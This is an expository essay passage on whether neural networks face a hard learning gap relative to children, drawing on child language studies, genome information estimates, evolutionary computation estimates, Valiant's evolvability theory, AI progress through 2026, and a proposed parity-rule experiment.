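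Researchers can test how much the starting point matters by training an ordinary network on roughly the language a child hears. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on 8.5 million words of speech to children and examined how they form questions. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can", which belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Is the dog that barking can swim?" The networks preferred questions that followed this word-order rule, a kind of mistake children almost never make.

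The training set was near the low end of what American children hear by age three, so more data might have changed the result. Training methods and tests have also varied between studies, so *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) provides a common set of tests and training collections of 10 to 100 million words.

Frank compared how quickly children and networks learn new words, using vocabulary records for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the study's model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ. If every hour of speech counted equally, κ would be 1. The fitted values for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by between 1,600 and 10,000, instead of by two. Networks trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had values of κ close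 to 1.

Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing mature, and because they use the language they already know to work out the rest. A better order of input is a less likely explanation. Parents do not usually fine-tune their speech to a child's level, and sorting the training text by age or simplicity does not improve language models. In parity learning, by contrast, training on the right examples first can make an infeasible problem easy.

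A learner that starts with most candidate rules already excluded needs fewer examples than one that doesn't, even if both have unlimited time. This could fully explain why networks need more data than children, without any computational barrier. A computational gap would exist only if the network failed despite having enough data for its own starting point. Frank's networks kept improving at a steady proportional rate, and models trained on far more text do learn the basics of language.

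### How much a genome can hold

The information in a newborn brain must come mostly from its genes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can store at most two bits. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, therefore put the maximum at 6 × 10^9 bits, but they expect the real content to be far lower because much of the sequence is random.

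We can get a rough figure from the parts of the genome that selection has preserved. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports an estimate that selection has preserved at least 11.6% of the genome, or 332 million bases, in mammals. An earlier estimate was 253 million. At two bits per base, these come to 83 and 63 megabytes, for the whole body and not just the brain. They are not strict limits, since selection can also spread a single bit of information over many sites.

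Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that listing the connections of the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits, about a million times their estimate for the genome. The genome can therefore contain only rules for wiring, such as which types of cell connect to each other, and many of the details must come from experience.

83 megabytes is still a very large hint. A list of 20 relevant facts among 1,000 takes 138 bits, so 83 megabytes could hold nearly five million such lists. The genome's limited size is therefore no reason to doubt that the brain's starting point could close a gap.

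Genes can encode complicated skills. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that innate wiring also lets animals learn quickly. For example, rats are born with a tendency to form maps of places, which they fill in by exploring.

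Shuvaev and colleagues tested part of this idea with artificial networks. They trained a small network, the "genome", to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one. In recognising handwritten digits, a large network whose connections came from a genome 322 times smaller was 94% accurate before any training of its own. Accuracy was 10% with random connections and about 98% after full training. For colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a genome 92 times smaller gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training.

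The networks started with more skill but did not learn faster from there. A genome trained on digits slowed learning slightly when the task changed to recognising clothes. But in a harder test, the first layers of a network for photographs helped with reading house numbers. The experiments support the claim that a small genome can hold a skill, but the evidence is mixed on whether it speeds up learning something new. Gradient descent can solve all of these tasks from scratch, so the experiments don't show whether a genome can get a learner through a hard region.

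### What evolution's search cost

If the genome acts as a hint, evolution had to find that hint. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes the calculation. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each performed 10,000 operations per second, about as many as a small worm. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10^41 operations.

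In the same essay, Nuño Sempere objects that this counts only the neurons. What a neuron does depends on what the animal encounters, so a computer rerunning evolution would have to simulate the surroundings too, which could add many orders of magnitude to the computation. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the size of this error but made little progress. They instead used the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun. If organisms had converted it into computation as efficiently as a human body or brain does, the totals would be 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 operations, respectively. Most organisms are probably less efficient, so Ahuja and Schmidt treat these totals as upper limits. They describe their report as an unpolished draft.

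Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead of animals. They estimated that repeating a billion years of neural evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is. The inputs they list imply a lower end nearer 10^34. The table converts their published range into a total number of operations.

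| Process | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 10^23 |
| A childhood, at 10^15 operations per second | 6 × 10^23 |
| Evolution, from the Sun's energy | at most 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 |
| Evolution, from the number of small animals | 10^41 |
| Evolution, from the number of neurons | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |

A computer performing 10^21 operations per second would need about three trillion years to perform 10^41. But engineers would not have to repeat everything evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom note that natural selection did not select only for intelligence, and that much of it acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. They also expect that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a faithful copy of nature. They could not estimate how much these differences would reduce the computation needed, but suggest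 that it might be by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Repeating the search also requires more than knowing how much computation it took. Lin observes in *Biological anchors external review* that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains human-level AI and that a computer can search efficiently. Without such a set, even 10^41 operations might not be enough.

### What selection can find

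Evolution cannot have found the brain's starting point by blind guessing. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. 10^40 random guesses are enough to find a particular string of about 133 bits, but the preserved part of the genome holds hundreds of millions of bits. Selection must have built up nearly all of that information gradually, through changes that were each useful on their own.

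Hledík and colleagues proved a limit on how much information selection can add in one generation. The limit is proportional to the population size and to a measure of how much fitness varies within the population. If all the variants survive and reproduce equally well, selection adds nothing. This would happen with a trait that depended on a parity, because a partly correct response would bring no benefit.

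Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, turned this into a theory of what evolution can and cannot achieve. The theory assumes an ideal response, +1 or −1, to each combination of conditions that an organism might meet. The organism's genes produce some actual response. Its performance is the average of

(ideal response) × (actual response)

over the conditions that occur, so it is 1 for perfect behaviour and 0 for behaviour unrelated to the ideal. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, selection compares their performance over a limited number of experiences, and a better variant takes over if there is one. A type of behaviour is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to the ideal with polynomial numbers of variants, experiences and generations.

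Suppose the ideal behaviour is to respond only when every condition in a certain set holds, and each condition holds half the time. Once a variant checks k of the right conditions and no wrong ones, adding another right one improves its performance by 2^(−k). Each improvement is half the size of the one before, but the early ones are large enough for selection to act on, and the later ones hardly matter. Valiant proved that such behaviour is evolvable. With 100 possible conditions and an allowed error of 0.1, his proof requires on the order of 700 generations, but about 10^18 experiences to test each variant, ignoring constants.

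Parities are not evolvable in Valiant's model of evolution. Selection in this model uses only average performance, which makes it a restricted kind of statistical query algorithm, and no statistical query algorithm can learn parities. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, recounts a more exact result by Feldman that evolution in this model is equivalent to correlational methods, such as standard training with squared error. Under some other ways of scoring performance, evolution is as powerful as general statistical queries, but it still cannot learn parities.

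Kanade also constructed a case in which evolution has a statistical–computational gap. Each ideal behaviour comes with a string that encodes enough examples to determine it, and selection can reveal this string one bit at a time in a reasonable number of generations. But if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time mutation mechanism can compute the behaviour from the string.

Valiant's theory counts against the idea that the brain's innate structure is as hard to learn as a noisy parity. Everything evolvable in his model is also learnable by statistical queries. If evolution found the structure this way, a learner given the same feedback could also find it in polynomial time, though that could still be too slow in practice. Valiant leaves open whether real evolution is more powerful than his model, but conjectures that it cannot go beyond what a polynomial-time learner could learn from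 examples.

Valiant proposes that complex organisms evolved in stages, each with its own ideal behaviour. An organism first evolves simple responses, then combines them into more complicated ones, and each layer has to be useful by itself. A staircase function is easy to learn for much the same reason. But this works only if the environment rewards the intermediate stages, and a learner that sees only the finished behaviour of modern humans does not receive those rewards. Evolution also learned from survival and reproduction, so its success does not show that the same structure can be learned from text.

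Luck may have replaced some of the stages. Shulman and Bostrom point out that any species able to ask how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet, however unlikely that was. They imagine a case in which it evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. That much luck is equivalent to guessing about 3,300 bits correctly, which is a tiny part of the genome but enough to specify 24 hidden parities, each over 20 of 1,000 bits.

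Whether such luck is plausible depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed. One approach, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses under which more observers exist, and this supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under other approaches, Shulman and Bostrom find that the evolutionary record rules out many specific ways intelligence could be exceedingly hard to evolve, but not all of them. We therefore have good reason to think that evolution found most of the brain's structure by small, useful steps, but weaker reason to think that every step was small and useful.

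### What people have written down

People have also been searching, and have written down much of what they found. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had thought for 30 years at 10^15 operations per second, the total would be about 10^35 operations. Most of that thinking went into daily life and left no record, but some of it produced methods that later generations could learn in an afternoon. Johannes Kepler spent years studying observations of Mars before he found that its orbit is an ellipse. A student can now read that result in one sentence of a textbook and check it against the observations without repeating the search.

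Human text gives the models trained on it help similar to the hints and worked steps that make parity learnable. If each new generation learns a skill from books, those books contain enough help for at least one kind of learner. The argument for a gap is therefore weak for abilities that people acquire by reading and instruction.

That learner, however, has a human brain. Textbooks leave out what every reader already knows, and nobody has written down the rules by which the genome wires the brain. Valiant remarks that the training data for a machine with human-level performance may need to cover what evolution learned as well as what individuals learn. Text may provide some of this indirectly, since the people who wrote it used the innate abilities that evolution gave them. But it shows only the behaviour those abilities produce, without the stages by which evolution built them.

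Written records also tend to include the successful attempt and leave out the failed ones. A published proof shows why a theorem is true, but usually not how its author decided what to try. A learner could imitate finished proofs and still have to discover for itself how to search for new ones.

How much a model learns also depends on the kind of text. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard. With more data, the models improved acceptably on tests of grammar, but on tests of meaning and world knowledge they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. One possible reason is that people talking to a toddler rarely describe what both of them can see, whereas a written story has to describe its scene. A child who can see the scene could therefore learn from words that are not enough for a model with only the transcript.

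### What trained models can already do

By the end of 2026, AI systems had many of the abilities that a gap might have put out of reach. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Earlier that year, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's forecast, put this length at close to one day. In November, METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. Models have also done original mathematics, including the 3-SAT algorithm that an internal Claude model found in October.

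These abilities are not in a hard region for a learner with the data, computation and training methods that produced them. This success doesn't show that human text alone was enough, because developers also supplied network designs and feedback on the models' answers. That makes little difference to the gap argument, which is that no available side information would help.

A defender of the argument can reply that success is no evidence about the abilities models still lack. Every ability a model has learned was learnable, so a list of successes could grow for years without including anything from a hard region. This is correct, but the defender's claim then becomes narrower each time a model learns something new. To make the remaining claim more than a guess, the defender needs to name an ability and give a reason to think models will keep failing at it.

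Progress in training methods also makes it risky to infer a barrier from current failures. Cotra's forecast assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual factor at about 3. At that rate, the computation needed falls more than 200-fold in five years, rather than about 4-fold, so a model that failed in 2021 may have needed only a few more years of ordinary improvements.

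### What a gap would look like from outside

A gap could show up as an ability that stops improving although data and computation keep growing. The overall record shows no such plateau. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the scaling laws, which predict a model's error from the resources used to train it, have mostly held. Frank gives the usual form for data:

L = E + B/D^β,

where L is the average error in predicting text, D is the amount of training data, and B and β are positive constants. With β = 0.3, for example, each doubling of the data removes about 19% of the error above E.

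The constant E is supposed to be the real randomness of text, but researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to models' errors, so it also includes any structure that none of the models could learn. The smooth fall in average error is therefore evidence against a gap that covers most of human language and thought, but not against a gap in one rare skill.

Sudden learning after a long period without progress would be another sign of a gap, since networks learn parities this way. In Frank's networks, knowledge of individual words built up gradually. But Frank also notes that the scaling law could arise from many separate pieces of knowledge, some common and some rare, each learned independently. If a model learned each piece abruptly but at a different time, its average loss would still fall smoothly. Researchers therefore have to test particular skills repeatedly during training to detect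 sudden learning.

Even a sudden improvement on a particular skill has other explanations. A test that gives credit only for fully correct answers can make gradual progress look abrupt. On a task of 20 independent steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 98% increases the share of fully correct answers from about 1% to about 67%. In parity, by contrast, accuracy stays at chance even when every partial answer receives credit.

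A third possible sign is that models learn something only when the training data show the intermediate steps. The closest public evidence is a change around 2024, when models began to spend more computation on each answer, typically by writing out their reasoning. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies this as the point when the length of tasks models could complete began to grow faster. The improvement fits the theorems on learning from intermediate steps, but it may instead reflect a limit on performing tasks rather than on learning them. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so even if it has learned a method perfectly, it may be unable to carry out a long calculation without writing out the steps.

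A researcher could separate these explanations by inserting a known rule into ordinary training text. For example, the choice between "big" and "large" at certain points could depend on whether an odd number of k features, chosen from a set of 1,000, occurred in the preceding passage. Each feature would have to occur about half the time, independently of the others. The researcher would know how much data is enough to determine the rule and could check whether the model learned it.

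The statistical-query bound for parity gives a rough prediction. Suppose a network with 10^12 weights trains for a million steps, with 1,000 examples of the rule in each step. The product of these three numbers is 10^21. There are about 2 × 10^19 possible rules with eight relevant features and 3 × 10^23 with ten, so training could succeed with eight features but would probably fail with ten, even though fewer than 100 noiseless examples determine either rule. A second version of the text could use the same ten features in a staircase function. If the model learned the staircase but not the parity, the features themselves would not explain the failure.

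The researcher would also have to give the task to people. If people also failed to learn the parity, the model's failure would not put it below human level. The most informative result would be a rule that people learn reliably but models miss even with far more data than the rule requires. If a short hint or a few worked steps then let the model learn it, the model's difficulty would have been in finding the rule, not in representing or applying it.
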